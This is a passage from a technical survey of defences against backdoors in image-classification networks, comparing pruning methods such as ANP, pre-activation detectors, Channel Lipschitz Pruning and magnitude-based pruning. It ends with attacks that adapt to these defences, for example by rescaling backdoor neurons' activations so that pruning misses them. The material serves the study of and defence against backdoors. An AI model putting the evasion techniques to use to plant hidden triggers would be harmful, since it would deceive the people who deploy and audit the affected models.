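*Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) prunes neurons with the highest peak activations first. On German traffic signs, it reduced attack success only from 81.61% to 48.42%, while clean accuracy fell from 96.91% to 95.21%. It can prune a normally active backdoor neuron early if that neuron has high peaks on clean pictures.

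### Perturbing the neurons instead of the picture

A trigger is harder to reconstruct if it covers the whole picture or changes from one picture to the next. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) use clean pictures without a trigger and make small changes to the neurons instead.

Each neuron gets two numbers. One, $\delta$, changes all its incoming weights in the same proportion, and the other, $\xi$, changes its bias. The total that the neuron passes to the ReLU becomes

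$$z = (1+\delta)\sum_i w_i x_i + (1+\xi)\,b.$$

Both numbers must stay between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. With $\epsilon = 0.4$, for example, no weight or bias can change by more than 40%. A gradient search looks for the changes within this budget that most reduce the network's accuracy on clean pictures.

Wu and Wang tried this on three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. One was clean, one had a BadNets backdoor, and one had an input-aware backdoor, which uses a different trigger for each picture. At every budget, the backdoored networks made more errors than the clean one. They misclassified most of these pictures as the attacker's target label, although no picture contained a trigger. The clean network did not misclassify pictures as that label.

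The network's sensitivity might have come from class imbalance alone, because poisoning left the target class with 7,250 training pictures and every other class with 4,750. To test this, Wu and Wang trained a clean network on data with the same imbalance. It was hardly more sensitive than an ordinary clean network, so the sensitivity came from the backdoor.

Their explanation assumes that a backdoor neuron is dormant on clean inputs but can become active after a small change. Neuron E from the six-neuron example shows how. Its total on a typical clean picture is 5 − 7 = −2, where the 5 comes from its weights and the −7 is its bias. If the weights grow by a fraction $\epsilon$ and the bias shrinks by the same fraction, the total becomes

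$$5(1+\epsilon) - 7(1-\epsilon) = -2 + 12\epsilon.$$

The total is positive when $\epsilon$ exceeds about 0.17. At $\epsilon = 0.4$ it is 2.8, and E responds to a clean picture as it would to one containing part of the trigger.

Wu and Wang start the search from random values of $\delta$ and $\xi$, so it can find this change even though a dormant neuron receives no gradient. With a budget of 0.4, about one random start in six makes E's total positive on this picture, and the search can raise it from there.

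### Learning which neurons to delete

Adversarial Neuron Pruning, or ANP, uses this sensitivity to choose neurons. The defender gives every neuron a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies its incoming weights, and adjusts all the mask values together to solve

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\,L(m\odot w,\,b) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n} L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big].$$

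The symbols are as follows:

- $n$ is the number of neurons, $w$ stands for all the weights and $b$ for all the biases.
- $L$ is the network's error on the defender's clean data.
- $\odot$ multiplies the weights or bias of each neuron by that neuron's own number.
- $\delta$ and $\xi$ are the perturbations, and $\epsilon$ is their budget.
- $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two errors.

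The first error is the masked network's error on clean data, which keeps the mask from removing useful neurons. The second is the masked network's error after the worst perturbation the search can find. Lowering a sensitive neuron's mask value reduces this second error. With a mask value of 0, the same perturbation would leave E's total at 5 × 0.4 − 4.2 = −2.2, so E would stay dormant.

All mask values start at 1. For each batch of clean pictures, the defender draws random perturbations, makes them more damaging with one gradient step, and then adjusts the mask to reduce the combined error. After 2,000 rounds, the defender prunes every neuron with a mask value below 0.2. Pruning here sets the incoming weights to zero but leaves the bias, which harms clean accuracy less. Many networks contain batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's total and would cancel out some of the perturbations.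 In those networks, the defender perturbs and masks the numbers that control the rescaling instead.

The method needs little data because it adjusts few numbers. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons.

### Results with 500 clean pictures

Wu and Wang gave the defender 500 clean images, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and set $\epsilon = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.2$. The table shows percentages averaged over five runs, with fine-pruning results on the same data for comparison.

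| Attack | Clean accuracy, before → after ANP | Attack success, before → after ANP | Attack success after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.7 → 90.2 | 100 → 0.5 | 5.3 |
| Blended (a faint pattern over the whole picture) | 94.8 → 93.4 | 100 → 0.5 | 65.4 |
| Input-aware, one target label | 93.9 → 92.6 | 98.5 → 0.9 | 20.7 |
| Input-aware, every label shifted by one | 94.1 → 92.8 | 92.9 → 0.9 | 32.4 |
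| Clean-label (poisoned pictures keep their correct labels) | 93.8 → 92.7 | 99.9 → 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Sinusoidal (a wave pattern over the picture) | 93.6 → 93.4 | 94.3 → 0.3 | 0.3 |

Without fine-tuning, ANP reduced attack success to below 1% in five of the six cases, and clean accuracy never fell by more than the 4 points that Liu and colleagues had allowed. With only 50 clean images, attack success was still at most 5.7%, but clean accuracy fell by 4 to 8 points.

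The perturbations were essential. When the researchers optimised the mask for clean accuracy alone, no mask value came close to 0 and the backdoor still worked. Pruning the neurons with the smallest mask values eventually removed the backdoor, but also removed many useful neurons.

How hard the search tries to damage the network also matters, as a test on the blended attack shows:

| Budget $\epsilon$ | Gradient steps | Neurons pruned | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
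|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 159 | 93.6% | 65.2% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 259 | 92.7% | 0.9% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 233 | 93.4% | 0.5% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 296 | 94.3% | 31.3% |

A weak search misses backdoor neurons, while a very strong one makes so many neurons look sensitive that the method cannot tell which carry the backdoor. It then prunes more neurons but leaves more of the attack intact. A real defender can measure only clean accuracy, which was highest in one of the two cases where the defence failed. Wu and Wang suggest that the defender carry out a known attack and tune the settings on it. In their tests, settings that worked against BadNets also worked against the blended attack.

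The backdoor's location affects the result too. In a small digit network, pruning two neurons in the second convolutional layer reduced attack success to 0.43% and left clean accuracy at 99.04%. Applying ANP only to the fully connected layer pruned 150 neurons and left attack success at 4.42% and clean accuracy at 92.48%.

### Does ANP see an active backdoor neuron?

ANP does not rank neurons by activation, so it may still prune a backdoor neuron that clean inputs activate. But the explanation for why ANP works assumes that the backdoor neuron is dormant on clean inputs, and an active one may be much less sensitive to perturbation.

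Two neurons might both produce 2 on a clean picture and 20 when the trigger is present. The first has no bias, so increasing its weights by 40% raises its clean activation only to 2.8, far below 20. In the second, the weights contribute 9 to the clean activation and the bias −7. Increasing the weights by 40% and shrinking the bias by 40% raises the activation to 12.6 − 4.2 = 8.4. The two neurons rank equally by activation, but ANP is much more likely to detect the second. In a real network, changes in earlier layers can add to the effect, so the first neuron might still be sensitive.

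The first error in the objective also works against the defender here. If clean predictions depend on the neuron, lowering its mask value makes them worse. ANP balances that loss against the neuron's sensitivity, and may keep the neuron. Wu and Wang did not test this, because none of their attacks deliberately places the backdoor in neurons that clean predictions depend on.

### Neurons with two groups of activations

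In *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (2022), Zheng, Tang and colleagues look at the full range of a neuron's responses instead of its average. They use the pre-activation, the total before the ReLU, because the ReLU turns every negative total into zero. In a convolutional layer, where a neuron has one total for each position, they take the highest.

For most neurons, the pre-activations of many pictures form a single bell curve, and a trigger hardly moves it. For a backdoor neuron, clean and triggered pictures form two separate curves. If a share $\rho$ of the pictures is poisoned, the combined distribution is

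$$(1-\rho)\,\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2) + \rho\,\mathcal N(\hat\mu,\hat\sigma^2),$$

where $\mathcal N$ is the normal distribution, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance for clean pictures, and $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma^2$ are those for triggered ones. Zheng, Tang and colleagues turned this into two ways of finding backdoor neurons, for defenders with different data.

**Entropy.** This detector needs the poisoned training data, but the defender does not need to know which examples are poisoned. It suits someone who has trained a network on data from an untrustworthy source. A user who receives a finished model from a malicious supplier would not normally have that data.

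The detector calculates the differential entropy of each neuron's pre-activations,

$$h = -\int p(z)\log p(z)\,dz,$$

where $p(z)$ is the probability density of the value $z$. Among all distributions with the same variance, the normal distribution has the highest entropy. After the defender rescales every neuron's pre-activations to a variance of 1, a neuron with one bell curve has an entropy of about 1.42, and one with two separate curves has less. Suppose that 10% of the pictures are poisoned, that clean pictures average 0 and triggered ones 6, and that both groups have a variance of 1. The entropy is then about 1.0, and the defender prunes the neuron if this is unusually low for its layer.

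**Batch-normalisation statistics.** This detector needs only the model and a few clean pictures. A batch-normalisation layer stores the mean and variance of each neuron's totals during training. If the training data contained triggered pictures, they affected the stored values. The defender calculates the mean and variance again on clean pictures and compares them with the stored values, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

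$$D = \log\frac{\tilde\sigma}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu-\tilde\mu)^2}{2\tilde\sigma^2} - \frac12.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance on clean pictures, and $\tilde\mu$ and $\tilde\sigma^2$ are the stored values. In the same example, the neuron has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on clean pictures, but a stored mean of 0.6 and a stored variance of 4.24, so the divergence is about 0.38. A neuron that does not respond to the trigger would have a divergence close to 0.

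With either detector, the defender prunes neurons more than a fixed number of standard deviations from their layer's average. Zheng and colleagues used three for CIFAR-10 and four for Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes. On CIFAR-10, they tested seven attacks that each succeeded on more than 93% of triggered pictures before pruning. Pruning reduced the success rates to 0.6–8.9% with the entropy detector and 0.6–7.0% with the stored statistics, and clean accuracy never fell by as much as one percentage point.

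On Tiny-ImageNet, both methods reduced the success rates of six of the seven attacks to 1.6% or less. The exception was Refool, whose trigger looks like a reflection in glass. Its success rate fell from 80.6% to 17.1% with the entropy method and to 23.8% with the method that uses stored statistics. The researchers suggest that Refool's clean and triggered curves lie closer together than those of the other attacks.

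The comparison with stored statistics took 0.39 seconds for 500 pictures, while ANP took about 26 seconds. Ten clean pictures were enough to defend against BadNets, the clean-label attack and the blended attack.

Both detectors should find a high-ranked backdoor neuron, since neither relies on how active the neuron is on clean pictures. If neuron E averages 2 on clean pictures and 7 on triggered ones, the gap still lowers its entropy and shifts its stored statistics. This holds only if the data included triggered pictures. Statistics recorded before the backdoor was inserted would not reveal it, and a malicious supplier controls the stored statistics along with the rest of the model. Zheng and colleagues left out attacks that modify the weights directly, including the Trojaning Attack.

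The threshold can also miss backdoor neurons if they make up too large a share of a layer. Suppose a share $p$ of the layer's neurons have the same suspicious score and all the others have the same normal score. Each suspicious neuron is then $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ standard deviations from the average, which exceeds the threshold of 3 only if $p$ is below 10%. Zheng and colleagues assume that backdoor neurons are a small minority, which was evidently true of most networks they tested.

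### Unlearning and recovering

*Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2023) describes a defence that makes the network forget its proper task and then relearn it. The defender first changes the neurons to maximise the error on a small set of clean samples, then minimises the error on the same samples so that the network recovers. The recovery should depend on neurons that perform the proper task and not on those that serve only the backdoor, which the defender prunes.

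This method needs neither a trigger nor the poisoned data, and it does not assume that backdoor neurons have low activations. However, it separates neurons by whether they help with the clean task. A high-ranked neuron that serves both the clean task and the backdoor would help with the recovery, so the defender would probably keep it. The method would more easily find a neuron that clean inputs activate but that contributes little to the right answer.

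### Masks that can be inverted

ANP learns which neurons to remove. In *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) learn a pruning mask that can be inverted. The mask should remove the backdoor and keep the clean task, and its inverse should do the opposite. If both work as intended, the defender has better evidence that the mask has separated the backdoor from the clean task.

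Deleting one half of a network or the other would ruin it in both cases, because the two tasks share most of their neurons. Each neuron therefore has two learned values, $a$ and $s$. The value $a$ places the neuron on the clean or the backdoor side, and $s$ indicates whether both tasks need it. The mask $a'$ and its inverse $\bar a'$ are

$$a' = \sigma\big(k(a-\tfrac12)\big) + s\,\sigma\big(k(\tfrac12-a)\big),$$

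$$\bar a' = \sigma\big(k(\tfrac12-a)\big) + s\,\sigma\big(k(a-\tfrac12)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and a large $k$ makes it act almost like a switch. This gives three kinds of neuron:

| Neuron | $a$ | $s$ | Normal mask | Inverse mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean task only | near 1 | near 0 | keeps it | deletes it |
| Backdoor only | near 0 | near 0 | deletes it | keeps it |
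| Shared | any value | near 1 | keeps it | keeps it |

The defender has no trigger, so the method makes its own substitutes:

1. Using clean pictures, the defender adjusts the masks until the normally masked network agrees with the original and the inversely masked one does not.
2. For each clean picture, the defender searches for a change that makes the original network give a different answer and makes the inversely masked network give that same answer. The inverse mask has removed the neurons specific to the clean task, so the change should work mainly through the backdoor.
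3. The defender adjusts the masks so that the normally masked network classifies the changed pictures correctly, while still meeting the earlier conditions.

Dunnett and colleagues tested this on 288 combinations of eight attacks, four network designs, three datasets and three proportions of poisoned data. The table gives median results in per cent. Accuracy loss is the drop in clean accuracy as a percentage of its original level.

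| Clean pictures per class | Invertible masks, attack success | Invertible masks, accuracy loss | ANP, attack success | Reconstructive pruning, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 | 17.3 | 51.4 | 71.1 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 9.8 | 25.2 | 80.6 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 6.5 | 16.7 | 80.6 |

The median accuracy loss for ANP and reconstructive pruning was 0.0 in every row, which suggests that they often pruned very little. Invertible masks removed far more of the backdoor but also reduced accuracy more. A 17.3% loss is large, and even 6.5% would exceed the 4-point loss allowed in 2018 in an accurate network, though Dunnett and colleagues call the extra loss marginal. ANP did much worse than Wu and Wang reported for one network design and one dataset.

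Removing a backdoor does not guarantee that the network will classify triggered pictures correctly. Dunnett and colleagues measured this separately, with a score that is 0 when recovery is complete. With 100 clean pictures per class, their invertible-mask pruning scored 21.2 and ANP scored 56.9. Zhu and colleagues' sharpness-aware fine-tuning did better, at 15.5, with no median loss of clean accuracy. With two pictures per class, invertible masks did better, scoring 38.9 against 55.3 for sharpness-aware fine-tuning, so the case for pruning is stronger when the defender has very little clean data.

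The method worked better when the artificial changes imitated the backdoor more closely. Attack success was lower when more of the changed pictures received the attacker's target label. A defender does not know the target label, so they cannot check this directly.

Dunnett and colleagues also tried the method on vision transformers, a newer type of image network, trained on German traffic signs. They pruned dimensions of the network's internal representation instead of convolutional channels. Median attack success was at most 6.9% for BadNets and 0.1% for BPP, an attack that reduces the picture's range of colours. For the input-aware attack, it was between 67% and 73%.

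Invertible masks would probably keep a high-ranked backdoor neuron if the clean task also needs it. The method may still detect the backdoor's effect, because the inverse mask also keeps shared neurons and the artificial perturbations can act through them. But the normal mask keeps shared neurons by design, so the defender can remove the backdoor only by deleting other neurons that carry its signal. If all the neurons that carry the signal are shared, pruning cannot remove the backdoor.

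## Finding backdoor neurons from the weights, 2022–2024

All the defences described so far need either clean pictures or the poisoned training data. In 2022, researchers began to look for backdoor neurons using only the network's weights, and found that these neurons often have unusually large weights. Pruning usually starts with small weights, so an attacker may choose a neuron with large weights to survive it, but this choice can make the backdoor easier to find.

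### Why deleting the smallest weights is a poor defence

Compression methods that remove the smallest weights first can spare a backdoor, as in the six-neuron example. *Quarantine* (2022) similarly found that three pruning methods developed for compression all preserved the backdoor, while random pruning did not. In one heavily pruned network, the attack succeeded on 94.49% of triggered pictures although clean accuracy was 11.38%. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because a network that gave almost every picture the attacker's label would produce about the same result in a task with ten classes.

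Compression can activate a backdoor. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) describes backdoors that have very little effect until the user prunes the network. The attacker designed them for users who prune 30% to 50% of the network, but they still worked fairly well outside that range and when the user's pruning method differed from the attacker's. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) reports a similar experiment, in which the image network MobileNetV2 switched reliably to the backdoor behaviour once the researchers had set the smallest half of its weights to zero. The deleted parts of these networks must have been suppressing the backdoor.

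*RIBAC* (2022), which describes an attack on compressed networks, warns that small weights can also be important to a backdoor. A low rank by weight is therefore not a good enough reason for a defender to delete a neuron.

### How strongly a neuron can respond to its input

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) introduce Channel Lipschitz Pruning in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*. They reason that because a small trigger completely changes the network's answer, some neurons must be very sensitive to small changes in the picture. Unlike the pre-activation detectors, which the same researchers developed, this method needs no data.

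They measure sensitivity with the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a function's output can change for a given change in its input. For a function $g$, it is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$|g(x)-g(x')| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$. The exact constant is hard to calculate for a neuron deep inside a network, but the weights give an upper bound. For neuron $k$ in layer $l$, it is

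$$L_k^{(l)} \le \|w_k^{(l)}\|\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma(W^{(i)}).$$

Here $\|w_k^{(l)}\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the neuron's incoming weights, and $W^{(i)}$ is the table of all the weights in layer $i$. The spectral norm of that table, $\sigma(W^{(i)})$, is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. The factors multiply because the difference passes through one layer after another. The ReLU never magnifies a difference, so it adds no factor.

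All neurons in a layer share the same earlier layers, so the product is the same for all of them and the defender only has to compare the first factor, which I call the score $c_k$. For a convolutional neuron, Zheng and colleagues arrange the filter's weights in a matrix and use its spectral norm as the score. They include any batch normalisation that follows, since it also rescales the neuron's output.

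The defender then deletes every neuron for which

$$c_k > \mu + u\,s,$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in that layer. The researchers set $u$ to 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny ImageNet.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Neuron E in the six-neuron example has incoming weights of 5 and 3, so its score is $\sqrt{25+9} \approx 5.83$. Suppose it belongs to a layer with 50 other neurons, 25 with a score of 1 and 25 with a score of 2. The mean score is then 1.58 and the standard deviation is 0.78. With $u = 3$, the threshold is $1.58 + 3 \times 0.78 \approx 3.92$, so the defender deletes only E.

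This calculation does not use E's bias of −7. An attacker who raises the bias to make E active on clean pictures may evade pruning by activation, but E's score will still be 5.83.

The rule works only if the layer is reasonably large. In a layer of six neurons, no score can be more than $\sqrt5$ (about 2.24) standard deviations above the mean, so with a threshold of 3 the rule would never delete a neuron.

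### Pruning from the top of the ranking

Liu and colleagues pruned from the bottom of a ranking, which tends to spare high-ranked neurons. Channel Lipschitz Pruning starts from the top, so the defender removes a neuron with very large weights immediately and loses only that neuron's contribution to clean accuracy.

Large filters are more useful on average, so a defender cannot delete many of them. Deleting only filters more than $u$ standard deviations above the mean limits the number removed, because at most a share of $1/(1+u^2)$ of any list of numbers can lie that far above its mean. This share is 10% for $u = 3$ and just under 4% for $u = 5$. The limit holds without any clean data, but a backdoor spread evenly over more than a tenth of a layer would not stand out.

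### Results without any data

To check that a high bound indicates a backdoor neuron, Zheng and colleagues measured each neuron's trigger-activated change, the average difference in its output with and without the trigger. In a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, most of the neurons with an extremely high change also had an abnormally high bound. A defender who doesn't have the trigger can't measure this change but can still calculate the bound.

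On CIFAR-10, pruning reduced the average success rate of seven attacks from 98.72% to 2.81% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.67 points. Fine-pruning left the average at 39.29% and Adversarial Neuron Pruning left it at 18.23%, although both used 500 clean images. On Tiny ImageNet, the average fell from 97.47% to 1.89%, and clean accuracy fell by about one point. The calculation took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor.

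A defender with no data will struggle to choose $u$, because they cannot measure its effect on clean accuracy. Values between 3 and 4 worked well on most network designs, but the best value for VGG-16 was about 9, which failed on the others.

Two later teams tested the method alongside their own defences. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, used the same network design as Zheng and colleagues. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, used two other designs. The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10 after Channel Lipschitz Pruning, in per cent. The averages cover different sets of attacks.

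| Tested by | Network | BadNets | Trojaning Attack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Li, Jiang and Yi | ResNet-18 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 21.4 |
| Lin and colleagues | PreAct-ResNet18 | 77.5 | 100 | 78.0 |
| Lin and colleagues | VGG19-BN | 6.6 | 99.7 | 52.6 |

The two ResNet-18 tests gave similar results for ordinary attacks. The average attack success rate was higher in the second test because of three attacks that manipulate the network's internal features or learn their own triggers, each of which still succeeded more than 58% of the time. The method mostly failed on the other two networks, PreAct-ResNet18 and VGG19-BN. Lin and colleagues suggest that it depends on a particular arrangement of convolution and batch normalisation, which PreAct-ResNet18 changes. This cannot fully explain the failures, because VGG19-BN uses the standard arrangement.

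### Large weights that ordinary fine-tuning leaves alone

Zhu and colleagues compared the length of each neuron's weight vector with its trigger-activated change under ten attacks on PreAct-ResNet18, and found that the two were highly correlated. Channel Lipschitz Pruning failed on the same architecture in the later tests, perhaps because the backdoor neurons ranked high in their layers but fell short of three standard deviations above the mean.

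Because ordinary fine-tuning hardly changes these weights, Zhu and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimisation, a form of training that solves

$$\min_w \max_{\|T_w^{-1}\epsilon\|\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon),$$

where $L$ is the error on clean data, $\epsilon$ a disturbance of the weights $w$, and $\rho$ its budget. $T_w$ contains the absolute values of the weights, so larger weights can receive larger disturbances. The training has to find weights that still work when disturbed, and it reduced the largest ones most. With 5% of the clean training data, average attack success fell from 95.71% to 2.47%, compared with 38.81% after ordinary fine-tuning. Large weights can therefore expose a backdoor to fine-tuning as well as to pruning.

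### Weights that are too large for their usefulness

Li, Jiang and Yi compare a filter's size with how much it helps on clean inputs. They call the length of its weights its magnitude, and measure its importance by the increase in clean error when they delete it:

$$I_j = L(\theta \text{ without filter } j) - L(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. In a clean network, magnitude and importance usually rise together. One reason is weight decay, a common training setting that keeps shrinking all weights, so that only those that reduce the error stay large.

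A backdoor weakens this relation. Some of the filter's weights serve the backdoor and add to the filter's magnitude, but deleting them does not increase the clean error. In the six-neuron example, B and E have similar weight sums, 9 and 8, so weight size alone barely distinguishes them. But B matters a great deal to clean accuracy and E contributes almost nothing, so E's weight sum is far too large for its contribution.

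The researchers found this pattern in most backdoor filters under six attacks. They also found what they call hybrid filters, whose deletion harmed both the clean task and the backdoor. Other pruning defences often assume that such filters are rare.

### Three objectives for Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning

The defence gives each filter a mask value $m_j$ that multiplies its weights. The first objective, the weight penalty, charges for keeping large filters:

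$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[L(m\odot\theta)+\lambda\sum_j m_j\|\theta_j\|\Big],$$

where $\theta_j$ are the weights of filter $j$, $n$ is the number of filters and $\lambda$ sets the price. Keeping B adds to the penalty but prevents a large increase in error. Keeping E adds almost as much and prevents nothing, so E's mask value falls.

This was enough for BadNets and for WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the picture. But some advanced attacks may leave backdoor filters with small magnitudes, which resemble the harmless filters that a network hardly uses. The second objective, clean suppression, makes the network forget the clean task:

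$$\max_\theta\big[L(\theta)-\mu\|\theta\|^2\big].$$

The defender raises the model's error on clean data while shrinking the weights, with $\mu$ controlling the shrinkage. Weights used for the clean task shrink faster than those used for the backdoor, so the backdoor filters become relatively larger. The defender then applies the weight penalty.

The third objective, clean preserving, protects useful filters in the original network. It allows mask values between 1 and 2 and rewards larger ones:

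$$\min_{m\in[1,2]^n}\Big[L(m\odot\theta)-\lambda\sum_j m_j\|\theta_j\|\Big].$$

In the experiments, this raised the masks of filters critical for clean accuracy and hardly changed those of backdoor filters. The defender adds the masks from the first and third objectives and deletes the filters with the lowest totals. Li, Jiang and Yi deleted 30 filters from each network.

With 500 clean pictures from CIFAR-10, the defence reduced the average success rate of ten attacks to 4.03%, from at least 97.8% for each attack. The reported average loss of clean accuracy is 2.19 points, but the results for the individual attacks average to a loss of only 0.7. The Trojaning Attack's success rate fell to 0.92%. DFST, which manipulates the network's internal features, was the hardest to stop and still succeeded 20.40% of the time. On photographs in 12 ImageNet classes, the defence reduced the average success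 rate of six attacks to 4.10%.

Backdoors were harder to find when there was less poisoned data. With 250 poisoned images, a BadNets attack with one target label still had a success rate of 10.40% after the defence, and clean accuracy fell from 92.35% to 85.76%. An attack that shifted every label by one still had a success rate of 44.38%, down from 63.51%. Li, Jiang and Yi think that backdoor neurons are harder to distinguish from clean ones when little of the data is poisoned.

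The same idea can detect a backdoor. The defender calculates the rank correlation between magnitude and importance before and after clean suppression, and suspects a backdoor if the correlation falls to a fifth or less of its original value. Across six attacks, this identified an average of 98% of backdoored networks, compared with 51% for Neural Cleanse.

### Ranking by how much the weights change

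Lin and colleagues also make the network forget its clean task, but they rank neurons by how much the weights change while it forgets. The defender trains the backdoored network to increase its error on clean data until accuracy falls to about 10%. The score of neuron $k$ is

$$\mathrm{NWC}_k = \sum_i |\theta^{\text{after}}_{ki}-\theta^{\text{before}}_{ki}|,$$

where $\theta_{ki}$ is the neuron's $i$-th weight and NWC stands for neuron weight change.

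The researchers compared these changes with those from a second experiment, in which they used triggered pictures to make the network unlearn the backdoor. Neurons that changed a lot in one experiment tended to change a lot in the other. The researchers suggest that the easiest way to spoil the clean task is to strengthen neurons that already respond strongly to the trigger, since their output can then drown out the clean signals. *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) describes another defence that flags neurons with unusually large weight changes during unlearning.

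The defence of Lin and colleagues then has two stages:

1. The defender returns to the original network and selects the 15% of neurons with the highest scores. Of all their weights, the defender sets the 70% that changed most to zero.
2. The defender fine-tunes the network on clean data, with a penalty on large gradients. This restores clean accuracy and makes the backdoor less likely to return.

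Deleting individual weights preserved more clean accuracy than deleting whole neurons. In tests on four attacks, the researchers zeroed just enough weights to eliminate the backdoor, then measured clean accuracy before fine-tuning. It was 81% to 83% when they zeroed only chosen weights within the selected neurons, but 70% to 76% when they zeroed every weight in those neurons, so the neurons evidently also contributed to accuracy on clean inputs.

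The gradient penalty also helped. SSBA is an attack that uses a different invisible trigger for each picture. Its success rate recovered from 0% to 7.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, but reached only 1.66% with the penalty.

Using 5% of the clean training data, the full defence reduced the average success rate of eight attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.29% to 2.18% without lowering average clean accuracy. Fine-pruning reduced the success rate to 54.67% and reconstructive pruning to 29.28%. With only 0.5% of the data, the full defence reduced it to 2.93%, but clean accuracy fell to 86.42%, about five points below its original level. The defence was less effective when the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the training data.

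### Are large-weight neurons a safe place for a backdoor?

These results undermine the general claim that a backdoor is safe in a neuron with large weights, because a defender who looks for outliers may find that neuron first. The risk of detection depends partly on whether the neuron's weights were already large or the attack enlarged them.

An attack that enlarges a neuron's weights gives the neuron more magnitude than it needs for clean inputs. Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning detects this excess, and Channel Lipschitz Pruning also detects it if the increase is large enough. Ordinary poisoning seems to produce the same excess even when the attacker does not choose any neurons. An attacker who controls training can try to keep the weights within the normal range, as some later attacks do.

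A neuron that already had large weights is harder to identify, because it need not be an outlier. In the invented layer of 51 neurons, a neuron with a score of 2 ranks near the top but is far below the threshold of 3.92. If the neuron also contributes a lot to clean accuracy, its magnitude matches its importance, and the clean-preserving objective will probably protect it. The two-stage defence might still find the neuron, because that defence ranks neurons by how much they change, not by their original size.

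The Trojaning Attack chooses a neuron of this kind. Retraining does not change the neuron's incoming weights, so its Lipschitz score stays the same as in the clean network. However, retraining strengthens the incoming weights of later neurons, and their scores may rise enough for the defender to break the backdoor by pruning them. This would not have worked in the 2018 face network, because Channel Lipschitz Pruning as published removes only convolutional channels and the chosen neuron came after all of them.

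The low success rates for the Trojaning Attack on ResNet-18 do not show whether the defences work as well on a neuron with naturally large weights as on one that the attack enlarged. All three teams poisoned a fixed share of the training pictures for this attack, as they did for the others, so they probably trained the trigger into a new network instead of altering a finished one. In that case, training could have enlarged any neuron's weights. A direct test would put the same backdoor into each kind of neuron, then run each defence on both. None of the three teams reports such a test.

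## Attacks that adapt to the newer pruning rules, 2019–2026

An attacker who controls training can influence all the scores that the newer pruning rules use. Researchers began testing such attacks in 2019, the year Neural Cleanse appeared. Some attacks make backdoor neurons look ordinary, some use layers that the defender does not prune, and some leave no separate backdoor neurons to find. In others, pruning the weights activates the hidden behaviour.

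### Shrinking the response to the trigger

Neural Cleanse first prunes the neurons whose mean activation changes most when the defender adds a reconstructed trigger. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, exploit the fact that this change depends on the scale of a neuron's activations. If the attacker multiplies all the activations of neuron $j$ by a constant $k$ between 0 and 1, the difference shrinks in proportion:

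$$|k\,\bar a_j - k\,\bar a_j^{\,\text{trig}}| = k\,|\bar a_j - \bar a_j^{\,\text{trig}}| \le |\bar a_j - \bar a_j^{\,\text{trig}}|.$$

With a small enough $k$, the defender prunes other neurons first. In the six-neuron example, $k = 0.01$ reduces E's difference from 6.9 to 0.069. A, B and C each have a difference of 0.1, so the defender deletes these three useful neurons before reaching E.

The backdoor can still work because the next layer can amplify the weaker signal. For example, an attacker can divide the incoming weights and bias of a ReLU neuron by 100 and multiply its outgoing weights by 100. The network's output stays the same for every input, but the neuron's score becomes a hundred times smaller.

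Tan and Shokri produce the smaller activations by retraining. They train an ordinary backdoored network and run the pruning defence on it to find the backdoor neurons. They then retrain it with a penalty that pushes those neurons' activations towards $k$ times their original values and keeps the other neurons' activations unchanged. They set $k$ to $10^{-5}$ in one network and $10^{-6}$ in another.

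The researchers gave the defender the exact trigger, so the test did not depend on how well Neural Cleanse could reconstruct it. In a DenseNet image-recognition network trained on German traffic signs, pruning removed the ordinary backdoor completely and reduced clean accuracy by about 8%. After the attack scaled down the activations, pruning reduced clean accuracy sharply while attack success rose. They suggest that deleting clean neurons makes the backdoor signal relatively stronger.

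Tan and Shokri had planned to test two types of network on two datasets, but pruning failed against the ordinary backdoor in two of the four combinations. In one of these, a VGG network trained on traffic signs, clean accuracy fell below 40% before the backdoor stopped working. They left both combinations out of the pruning tests, which leaves less evidence for their attack. The failures are also evidence against the defence, because the defender had the exact trigger and faced no adaptive attacker.

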